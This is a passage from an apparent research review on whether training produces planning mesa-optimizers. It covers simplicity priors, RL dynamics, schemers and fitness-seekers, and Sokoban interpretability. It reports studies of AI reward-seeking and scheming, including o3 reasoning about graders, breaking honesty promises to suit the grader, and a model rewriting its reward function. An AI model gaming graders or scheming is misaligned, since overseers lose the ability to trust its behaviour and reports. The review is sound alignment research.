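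Size and depth also have to be considered separately, because the shallowest solution may not be the smallest. Any yes-or-no function of 100 input bits has a circuit at most about 108 gates deep, which compares the input in parallel with every pattern that should produce a yes and then combines the results. So a search with more than 108 successive steps can never be the shallowest solution. But this circuit may need up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, so it is unlikely to be the smallest. A search that tests all its candidates in parallel can also be shallow, so even a strict limit on depth doesn't exclude every kind of search.

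The conjecture remains unsettled. The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* restated the version about deception in terms of circuit size, circuit depth and the running time of a Turing machine (an idealized computer). It collected arguments on both sides but cautioned that they lack formal proofs and may not apply directly to neural networks. A proof would be hard because showing that a particular problem has no smaller circuit is among the most difficult tasks in computer science, and nobody has a precise definition of an optimizer to use in the theorem.

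Real training doesn't find the smallest or fastest solution, so the size of the savings matters. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a rough estimate for one kind of extra reasoning, in which a model works out that doing well in training will serve some later goal. If a network can take 10,000 serial steps and this reasoning takes ten, it uses 0.1 percent of the computation. Storing a more complicated goal that makes the reasoning unnecessary might take 0.0001 percent of the weights. Carlsmith concludes that the extra time probably matters more than the space saved, but that both could be negligible compared with other factors, such as when the developers stop training. A search through many plans would take far more than ten steps, so a bias towards speed should affect it more.

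### What random networks compute

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the bias of a small network by setting its weights at random, without any training, and recording what it computed. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 outputs describes the network's behaviour completely. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3 × 10³⁸.

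They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each string came up. Some strings appeared very often, whereas without a bias practically none would have appeared twice. All of the frequent strings were simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure, which gives a low value to strings that keep repeating earlier pieces. According to the curve they fitted, the most common string should turn up in about one random network in ninety, and the probabilities of different strings should span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can show only about ten of those orders directly, so the rest is extrapolation. A larger network labelling a thousand photographs showed a similar pattern.

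This result alone doesn't show that the bias explains why trained networks work. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested that explanation by varying the strength of the bias. With a certain type of unit, starting from larger random weights weakens the bias. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training answers perfectly, and a learner that picked among these at random did no better than chance on the test. When the target was simple, the networks with the strong bias did well and those with the weaker bias did significantly worse. On very complex targets, all the networks did badly.

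Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the number of complex functions. There are about 2*ᴷ* functions with a complexity of *K* bits. If each has a probability of about 2⁻*ᴷ*, every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability fell only as 2⁻⁰·⁸*ᴷ*, functions with a complexity of 100 bits would together be 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as those with a complexity near zero.

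Mingard and colleagues also compared trained networks with networks whose random weights happened to fit the training data, and found that a given function appears with roughly similar probability in both groups. To a first approximation, training therefore finds the fitting functions that the largest share of possible weight settings produce. Whether it finds planners would depend on how large their share is, which no one has measured for a network of useful size.

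### Why a simple function need not be a short program

These experiments measured the complexity of a network's answers, while the compression argument is about the length of the procedure that produces them, so the experiments do not confirm the argument. Hubinger and colleagues cite the 2018 work as an example of an implicit bias towards simplicity, and say that the stronger such a bias is, the more it favours compressed policies such as mesa-optimizers. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what is supposed to be simple, and notes that Hubinger means the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down.

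If two networks play the same move in every position, one by searching and the other by looking moves up, they compute the same function and so have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity. A bias toward some functions over others therefore can't favour either network. The bias could still matter indirectly, because a search and a table that agree on the training positions will usually differ on new ones. If one mechanism takes up more room among the possible weights, training will also tend to find that one, but an experiment that records only the networks' answers can't detect this.

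A short program can also produce answers that look complicated. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would fit on a few pages. In the theoretical sense, which counts the shortest program and ignores how long it runs, perfect chess is therefore simple. A list of its moves would show little repetition, however, and no network could run the program, because the number of continuations is astronomically large. The theoretical result behind the 2018 paper is compatible with this. It is an upper bound on a function's probability,

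*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

where *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. The bound makes complex functions rare, but it doesn't make every simple function common. A function that is simple only because a short, slow search generates it can be as rare as any other.

For very small functions, the two ideas of simplicity do go together. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlated with the size of the smallest logical formula for it. But a formula's size limits how many operations it can use, so this is evidence of a bias towards functions that take little computation. The maze solver is short because it repeats a few instructions thousands of times. A network without loops cannot reuse a layer within a single pass, so it has to implement each repetition again in a later layer, with new weights, and loses most of the saving in length.

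### Half-built planners

Training may fail to find a compact planner even if the network could implement one, because nearly all training works by local improvement. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance. Proposing moves helps little if the network can't predict their results, and predicting results doesn't help unless the network uses those predictions to choose a move.

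Training may do little to strengthen planning while its parts are still weak. Suppose that planning needs four parts (proposing actions, predicting their results, judging the results and choosing accordingly), each with a strength between 0 and 1, and that the extra reward is the product of the four strengths. The gradient for each part, meaning how fast the reward rises as that part gets stronger, is then the product of the other three strengths. This gradient is 0.001 when all four strengths are 0.1, and 125 times as large, 0.125, when they are all 0.5. If one part is missing, the gradient for the other three is zero.

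The parts of a real planner depend on one another less than this. A network can use an estimate of how good a position is without looking ahead, and looking one move ahead may increase reward before the network can look two moves ahead. Training can build on each useful part. Planners are therefore much harder for training to reach where partial planning brings no reward, for instance on a puzzle that gives reward only for a complete solution and that no heuristic ever solves.

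Larger networks can implement more kinds of algorithm, including planners, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this to make mesa-optimizers easier to reach. But they also say that limited size forces a network to compress its policy, which favors planners. A larger network also has more room for heuristics, so it is unclear whether greater size makes planners more or less likely overall.

### What pretraining changes

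Most of these arguments are about networks that start with random weights. A pretrained language model has learned to continue texts in which people plan, so it can already produce all four parts of planning to some extent. In the calculation above, pretraining raises the strengths before reinforcement learning begins, which removes the worst of the reachability problem for the kind of planning that people write down.

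Written reasoning also removes much of the limit on depth. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out a million layer-steps in sequence, because each token it writes becomes input to the first layer. The same weights process every token, so the model can repeat a procedure without learning a separate copy for each repetition. This restores part of the compression argument, because a short routine for generating and checking plans can now run for a long time. A single token carries little information, but people manage long plans on paper under a similar restriction. The speed objection is therefore weaker for these models than for the networks that most of the debate was about, though developers who charge for every token still have a reason to penalize long reasoning.

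In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers, using language models and models that control robots. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on how far its behaviour on the new task had moved from that of the original model. They measured this distance as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs. They concluded that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find the solutions to a new task that are closest to the original model.

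An invented example shows what this means for planners. Suppose that a pretrained model solves a type of problem with a memorized formula in 9 percent of attempts and by planning in 1 percent, and fails in the other 90 percent. The KL divergence of a new policy *q* from the original *p* is

*D*(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log₂ (*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

summed over the possible attempts *y*. Among policies that always succeed, the closest one drops the failures and keeps the other proportions, so it uses the formula 90 percent of the time and plans 10 percent of the time. It is 3.3 bits from the original. A policy that always plans succeeds just as often but is 6.6 bits away. In practice, the simplest form of reinforcement learning would tilt the balance even further towards the formula, because the model tries it more often and so reinforces it more often.

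*RL's Razor* therefore supports each side on a different point. It implies that training can easily produce planning when the pretrained model already plans some of the time and planning earns the reward. It also implies that training is unlikely to replace a working mixture of habits with a single planner just because the planner is more elegant. If developers move to problems where the formula fails, planning starts to earn more reward than the formula, so training favors it. The nearest policy that solves a very hard task may also be far from the original model, so closeness is a weaker restriction in long training runs on such tasks.

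### Counting goals and counting planners

Another argument about what training finds is based on counting goals. Many goals would lead a capable planner to behave well during training, and only a few of them match what its developers intended. Unless something favors the intended goal, training will probably produce a different one. Carlsmith considers a version of this argument for "schemers", models that do well in training in order to gain power later. He finds a loose form of it somewhat persuasive, since training could produce a high-scoring schemer in many ways, but he describes it as a reason for agnosticism rather than conviction.

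Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, yet trained networks regularly succeed. So counting the possible solutions doesn't show which ones training finds. The unbiased learner in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues illustrates this, since it did no better than chance.

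The reply is convincing against a bare count, but it doesn't show that training finds the intended goal. Mingard and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same set as their training inputs. Success on such inputs can't show which of two equally simple goals a network has learned if the goals agree throughout training, as with the doors and the red things in the earlier maze example. *From SLT to AIT*, written at the company Goodfire AI, derives an upper bound on an idealized learner's total prediction errors that holds even when the new data differ in kind from the training data. This bound doesn't yet predict which of two simple goals gradient descent will find.

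More importantly for step 3, the argument counts goals and assumes that training produces a planner. Someone could accept the argument and still doubt that training produces planners, or reject it and expect planners with exactly the intended goals. Counting designs instead would probably favour heuristics, because the pieces of a patchwork of heuristics can be arranged in far more ways than those of a working planner. Defenders of the compression argument would give more weight to compact designs, while critics would weight each design by how easily training reaches it. The experiments on random networks support some such weighting in general, but they don't establish how much weight a planner should get.

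## When general reasoning outcompetes local habits during training

A pretrained model usually has several ways of approaching a task before reinforcement learning begins. On a programming problem, it might apply a familiar template in most attempts, work out a plan in a few, and reason about what the tests probably check in a very few. Training then changes how often the model uses each approach. For step 3, it matters whether an initially rare approach that works on almost every task can displace habits that each work on one kind of task.

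### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this process need not make reward the system's goal. He imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is processing the rubbish, the bin and the position of its arm, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but thoughts about the button have never led to reward, so it has no drive to seize the button. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

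Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward, because it equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Training also can't select for behaviour that never occurs. For example, it can't reinforce the 300 exact moves that would trigger a video game glitch worth a million points if the system never makes them, even though a reward optimizer would gain from them.

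Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the pseudonymous writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This claim is easiest to defend for systems that search at run time for the action with the highest predicted reward, because their programmers built that aim into them.

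Turner has made two concessions that matter for language models. In 2022 he granted that when a system trains on a broad set of tasks, every task might strengthen thoughts about reward, while each specific skill is strengthened only by its own task. He has also withdrawn his argument that a system would learn about reward too late in training for reward to become a main motive. A pretrained model has already learned about rewards and graders from text, so thoughts about them can occur in its earliest attempts, and training can strengthen those thoughts like any others.

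### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioral selection model*, a way to predict which motives training will favour. They start from "cognitive patterns", meaning any processing in the network that influences its actions, and draw a graph of what those actions cause. In a simple case, a pattern leads to an action that makes the tests pass, which earns reward, and the reward strengthens the pattern. The pattern then influences the deployed system, with further consequences in the world. According to the model, training should favour the patterns whose actions during training do most to give them influence in deployment.

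Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from an organisation that works on AI safety, describes three families of motive that do about as well as possible by this standard:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment, or at something just before it in the graph, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at something that comes after it, such as long-term power, and want influence in deployment as a means.
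- *Kludges* are patchworks of narrow drives and rules, aimed at things earlier in the graph, that together earn high reward on the training tasks.

Suppose a programming test contains a mistake and accepts only a wrong output. A fitness-seeker supplies the wrong output because the test determines its reward. A schemer does so because a low score might lead training to change it before it can act on its real goal. A kludge does so because it has a drive to get rid of failing tests. All three submit the same code and receive the same reward, so selecting on reward alone cannot favor one over the others.

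Something else must therefore determine which motivations training produces, and Redwood Research suggests two possible influences. First, a single goal that applies everywhere is simple, and training strengthens it in more situations than it does a narrow drive. This favours both fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Second, a schemer also needs some way of checking whether high reward still serves its long-term goal. If it always does during training, the check never changes an action, and the circuitry behind it may degrade.

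The argument that unused mechanisms waste away seems the weaker of the two. Training doesn't strengthen an unused mechanism, but it removes one only if a pressure towards small weights or interference from other updates wears it down. Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

Reward can't always separate one fitness-seeker from another either. A system might care about the reward for a whole attempt, or only about the *return* on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

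*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, and γ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. Developers of language models typically give one reward at the end of an attempt. Without discounting, every action in the attempt then has the same return, so a system that optimizes only for the return on its current action behaves just like one that optimizes for the return on the whole attempt.

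Whether training favors fitness-seekers over kludges is also a different question from whether it favors planners over heuristics. A fitness-seeker needs some ability to predict what will earn reward in an unfamiliar task. The parts of a kludge can be plain heuristics, but one of them could be a planner with a narrow aim, such as making the tests pass.

### The advantage of starting ahead

If two approaches earn the same reward, the commoner one tends to win. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 analysis from the research group Geodesic, demonstrates this with a policy that chooses among three options. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability of option *i*, *Rᵢ* its reward and *R̄* the policy's current average reward. Training adjusts a number θ*ᵢ* for each option, and the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their θs. On average,

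dθ*ᵢ*/d*t* = π*ᵢ*(*Rᵢ* − *R̄*)

An option therefore gains in proportion to its advantage and to how often the policy tries it. For two options that share the highest reward *R*, subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(θ₁ − θ₂)/d*t* = (π₁ − π₂)(*R* − *R̄*)

As long as some attempts still do worse, *R* is above the average, and whichever option is ahead pulls further ahead.

One example is the model from the previous section, which used a formula in 9 percent of attempts, planned in 1 percent and failed in the rest. Under these equations, planning first rises to about 2 percent, because training makes both successful strategies more common and failure rarer. It then declines as the formula displaces it. When the model succeeds in 99 percent of attempts, it plans in 0.4 percent, even though planning never earned less reward than the formula.

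*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same winner-take-all result for GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use to train language models on checkable answers. Among equally good options, the one with the highest initial probability wins. This holds even when the checker makes mistakes, as long as it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

Chance can also determine whether general reasoning or local habits prevail. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches of attempts and large updates, runs from the same starting point reached different outcomes, depending on what the policy happened to try in the first few steps.

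Training can eventually favor a higher-reward behavior that starts out rare, but this may take a long time. Geodesic's researchers gave honest work a reward of 0.8, for a model that could solve 80 percent of its tasks, and cheating a reward of 1, because it always worked. When cheating was rare enough at the start, the policy learned honest work first and switched to cheating only after much more training. The researchers caution that these results don't prove that language models behave the same way.

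### Reinforcement from many environments

With only one task, a rare general approach has little chance against a common habit that works equally well. *Physics of RL* (2026) examines what changes when a model trains on many environments at once, meaning many kinds of task, each with its own scoring. Its example of a general approach is *reward-seeking*, which means reasoning about what will earn reward or a good grade, and acting on it. (Whether such a motive has a cap is a separate matter, which belongs to step 4.)

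The essay sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, with reward-seeking or without it. In each environment, the average reward is

*R* = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

where *p* is the share of attempts with reward-seeking, *S* is the average reward of those attempts, and *L* is the average reward of the others. *L* stands for local skill, the habits that earn reward in one environment and may be useless elsewhere. If *S* is greater than *L*, reward-seeking has a positive *skill gap*, and training makes it more common.

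Each skill improves in proportion to how many attempts use it and to its *learnability*, which measures how fast it improves with practice. Both can eventually earn full reward, so the outcome depends on what happens before then. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win either by starting with a lead in skill that the local habit is too slow to close, or by starting level and improving quickly enough to get ahead.

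The number of environments matters because learning can *transfer* between them. When a model learns to reason about the grader more often in one environment, it also does so more often in similar ones, and practice at satisfying graders may also carry over. If all environments are alike, the equations are the same as for a single environment, except that each learnability increases with the number of environments, by an amount that depends on how well that ability transfers. When reward-seeking transfers well and local skill barely transfers, adding environments speeds up the learning of reward-seeking but has little effect on how fast local habits are learned.

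The essay calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins the *critical diversity*. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Simulations with up to 10,000 non-identical environments gave a similar pattern. They assumed that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers no worse than local skill, so they don't show that it has either property. The essay also rescales each simulation to make the thresholds comparable, so their absolute values mean little.

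Variety favours the general approach here, as it did in the bits model, but for a different reason. The bits model compares finished designs, while this one follows designs as they compete during training, where a good design can lose if it starts too rare.

### A worked example

The following calculation is a simplification with invented numbers, not the essay's own equations. In it, a general pattern occurs in 1 percent of attempts, and a local habit handles the rest. The log-odds of the pattern, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are then about −4.6. They must rise by a total of 4.6, to zero, for the pattern to become as common as the habit.

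Suppose the log-odds grow at a rate equal to the pattern's advantage in reward. This advantage starts at 0.2 and halves every 5 units of time as the habit improves. Over unlimited time, the total push is

∫ 0.2 × 2^(−*t*/5) d*t* = 0.2 × 5 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44

The pattern's log-odds therefore end at about −3.15, a share of 4 percent. By then, the habit has caught up, and reward no longer favours either of them. If there are several such environments, and each adds its whole push to the same pattern, the result is very different:

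| Environments | Total push | Final share of the general pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 4% |
| 2 | 2.89 | 15% |
| 3 | 4.33 | 43% |
| 4 | 5.77 | 76% |
| 6 | 8.66 | 98% |

The critical diversity, meaning the number of training environments at which general reasoning matches local habits, is four. This number depends heavily on transfer. If only a tenth of each environment's push toward general reasoning carries over to the others, it takes 23 environments to match local habits.

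The example also makes it look too easy for rare patterns to catch up, because it leaves out the factor of *p*(1 − *p*) by which the simplest form of reinforcement learning multiplies the push. At a share of 1 percent, this factor cuts the push to about a hundredth, so parity takes about 75 environments instead of four, even with full transfer. If the pattern starts at 0.1 percent, parity takes about 700 environments instead of five. These results are closer to the straight line in *Physics of RL*, where a much rarer pattern needs many times more variety. How common a pattern is after pretraining may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks.

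### What the toy model leaves out

A commenter pointed out that the model in *Physics of RL* includes no penalty for reasoning. Thinking about the grader uses tokens, and some developers penalize long answers. In the worked example, a penalty of only 0.02 per attempt would make the pattern's advantage negative after about 17 units of time. The pattern would then decline for as long as training continued, with either four or forty environments. The commenter also noted that training could favor general reasoning if one general skill is easier to learn than a separate habit for every environment.

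In this model, getting better at a task without thinking about the grader also doesn't improve attempts that do think about it. That is unrealistic, since an AI that knows exactly what the tests check still has to write the code. The author suggests a version in which local skill also raises the reward of reward-seeking attempts, but not the reverse, and expects reward-seeking to win more easily. In the worked example, its advantage might then level off at 0.02 instead of vanishing, and reward-seeking would reach parity in a single environment after about 165 units of time. Small differences that persist late in training can therefore matter more than a large advantage at the start. But if reward-seeking adds nothing to the local skill it depends on, even a slight disadvantage is enough to eliminate it.

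In the comments, the essay's author explained that the aim was only to distinguish acting in ways that earn reward from thinking about the grading process and optimizing for that. Steven Byrnes objected that this merges two separate distinctions. A system may or may not plan ahead, and it may or may not treat the grader as a part of the world that it could change. He used the example of a health assistant whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. All four combinations are possible:

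| | Treats the grader as something it can change | Takes the grader as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Plans to seize control of its reward signal | Plans to force the user into constant exercise |
| Doesn't plan ahead | Tampers slightly by chance, and training strengthens this into a habit | Drifts, one rewarded step at a time, into threatening the user |

Byrnes's objection matters for step 3, which is about planning, because a model can learn to think about graders without learning to plan well, and vice versa. According to the essay, the equations could describe any cognitive pattern that helps in enough of the training environments. That would include planning, but also arithmetic, which a commenter mentioned as a skill that probably transfers widely and has nothing to do with reward-seeking.

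### Reasoning about graders in OpenAI's o3

Reward-seeking has appeared in a real training run without deliberate encouragement. *Physics of RL* refers to cases described in a September 2025 anti-scheming paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The cases arose during the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training.

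*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines the same run. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario. In one test, the model must give a safety board a copy of answers it submitted earlier in private, and the board will deny it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. A late version of the model wrote in its reasoning that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

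During the run, the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test in a growing share of its attempts at such tests, from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, although the run contained no alignment tasks. Metagaming, the broader category, also rose on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its files for a grader more often. OpenAI has seen metagaming increase in more recent runs too.

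The model's actions did not change to match the change in its writing. Its rate of misaligned actions in the test with the safety board fluctuated without a clear trend, and successful cheating remained very rare in the training environments. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* expresses doubt that the published transcripts show metagaming at all. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the late model's reasoning as so long, and so full of guesses about what others want the model to think, that it can be interpreted in nearly any way.

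Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model's beliefs about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, fine-tuned two copies of the same version of o3 on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that ignores its grader's preferences has no reason to side with the grader in both cases.

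| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also varied the model's beliefs about harmless programming style preferences, such as which quotation marks the grader likes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose during the run, though the amount varied by evaluation. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little. This comparison matters because a later version of the model might simply have absorbed the documents better, which should have made it more responsive to everyone's preferences.

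These results are good evidence that o3 became more reward-seeking in this run, at least on these tasks, but weaker evidence of planning. To go from "the grader prefers double quotes" to using double quotes, o3 needs a belief about what the grader will reward. Given that belief, it could choose double quotes by following a single general rule, "do what the grader prefers", without comparing alternatives.

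Turner's narrower thesis also holds up. He has since said that he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He counts a model as a reward optimizer only if it tries to influence the reward signal itself, so o3 doesn't qualify for breaking promises and changing its programming style to suit a grader. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which a model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though researchers had gradually led it towards doing so.

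Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with further training, because following the grader's preferences works in many environments. *Physics of RL* uses the same reasoning. The comparison of early and late versions of o3 can't separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more training, but *Physics of RL* proposes smaller experiments that could. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps, fine-tune a language model until it reasons this way often enough for training to reinforce it, and then train copies on different numbers of those environments. If the toy model is right, copies trained on more environments should need less of the initial fine-tuning before reward-seeking takes over.

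## What game-playing networks turned out to compute

The experiments on o3 tested what the model writes and does, but a stored rule can produce the same behaviour as a plan. In a smaller network, researchers can look for the plan itself among the *activations*, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They have done this most thoroughly for puzzles and board games, where a plan is a list of future moves that they can compare with the moves the network then makes.

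### Sokoban and thinking time

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce a planner in a network without one built in. Their network has three layers, and each keeps a memory from one move to the next, laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for nine layers of computation in sequence. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and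 a small amount for every step. Nobody gave it the rules of the game or a procedure for trying out moves.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. A planner should handle new layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. After a billion steps of training, their network solved 99 percent of new levels, compared with 96 percent for a large conventional network and 57 percent for a network whose design imitates a search tree. When the researchers made their network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its results on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 percent. A simpler network, whose memory wasn't arranged like the board, did not improve with the extra time.

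The variety of levels also mattered. Networks trained on only a thousand levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than networks trained on larger sets did. Guez and colleagues think this is because a large set contains enough easy levels to help the network learn to solve the hard ones. If so, variety helps training reach a solution, in addition to affecting which solution is best.

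Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small network solved 94 percent of them in ten hours, while a larger network without a search program solved 80 percent in less than 48 minutes.

### Finding and editing a plan

Elaborate heuristics could also produce good results on new levels and a benefit from thinking time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore set three conditions for what happens inside the network. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained a network of the same design for 250 million transitions (single steps of the game) and tested each condition.

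The researchers looked for plans using probes, which are small statistical models that predict some fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would ever be pushed off that square and, if so, the direction of the next push. Another did the same for the player's movements. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square and had only 160 adjustable parameters, so it could hardly have worked out the solution itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the activations. Their predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

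Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. They designed levels with a short route and a slightly longer one, in which the unedited network takes the short route. They added the pattern the probe associates with "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made edits with random patterns of similar size.

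| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Box takes the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits should have made little difference if the network recorded its future moves without using the record. The results are strong evidence that it forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists of examples. In one, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In another, it changed its plan for which box should go to which target.

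The plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several routes growing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, an efficient method that works from both ends of a problem until the two searches meet. By contrast, the search that researchers usually build into reinforcement learning systems mostly works forward.

They also examined copies of the network saved every million transitions during the first 50 million transitions of training. The better the probes could read plans in a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given five extra steps of thinking time. So the plans and the benefit from extra thinking time appeared together, early in training.

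### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) found similar plans in another network of this type, using probes partly adapted from those of Bush and colleagues. Their probe could predict pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward.

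Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when the network's plan is worse than it usually is at that stage. While the network circles, the accuracy of its plan improves about 60 percent faster than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to do nothing, at a lower penalty than for moving, it replaced many of the circles with waiting.

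Training on reward alone therefore gave the network a habit of waiting until it has a better plan. Waiting is worth the penalty because a hasty push can lose the level. Without extra thinking time, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it needed the extra time to solve. The habit resembles the heuristic described earlier, which switches on a planning routine when planning is needed.

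Taufeeque and colleagues were less sure that the network searches. They define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value. They could not find a value for each plan in the activations, and the benefit from thinking time did not follow the amount of work a standard search program would need. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly in this sense.

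### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

A closer study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced much of the planning procedure to individual weights. The network's memory has 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number per square, like a map of the board. The study found that 59 of them are path channels, which store future moves. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

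The network fills in these maps with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square.

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player in the picture of the board. They start short pieces of path that lead away from the boxes and towards the targets.
2. Plan extension kernels lengthen each piece. If a box on one square will go right, the kernel adds a push to the right on the next square as well. One set of these kernels works forward from the boxes and another works backward from the targets. Weaker kernels pass the path on to a channel for a different direction, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight ahead.
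3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative numbers back along the path. This erases the last few steps of a dead end and lets another route develop.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the kernels between their channels make each one suppress the other. The stronger direction soon wins.
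5. The network copies the planned pushes into channels for the player's own movement and extends the player's path to the box in the same way. The number at the player's square then determines the next move.

The kernels encode the knowledge of consequences that this procedure needs, including that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right and that walls block the way. Some channels also store moves for later, such as when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

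Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this account by altering the network. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent. In a level with a dead end, they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Making the extension kernels 1.4 times as strong let the network solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. They found the same kinds of kernels in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights.

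By this report's definition, the network is a planner, because it forms possible routes, rejects those that its model of the game rules out, and acts on what remains. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that it is a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with a learned value function in its path channels. The numbers in those channels function partly as values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the higher one. The network compares pieces of paths square by square, which may also explain why the 2024 study found no value for each complete plan.

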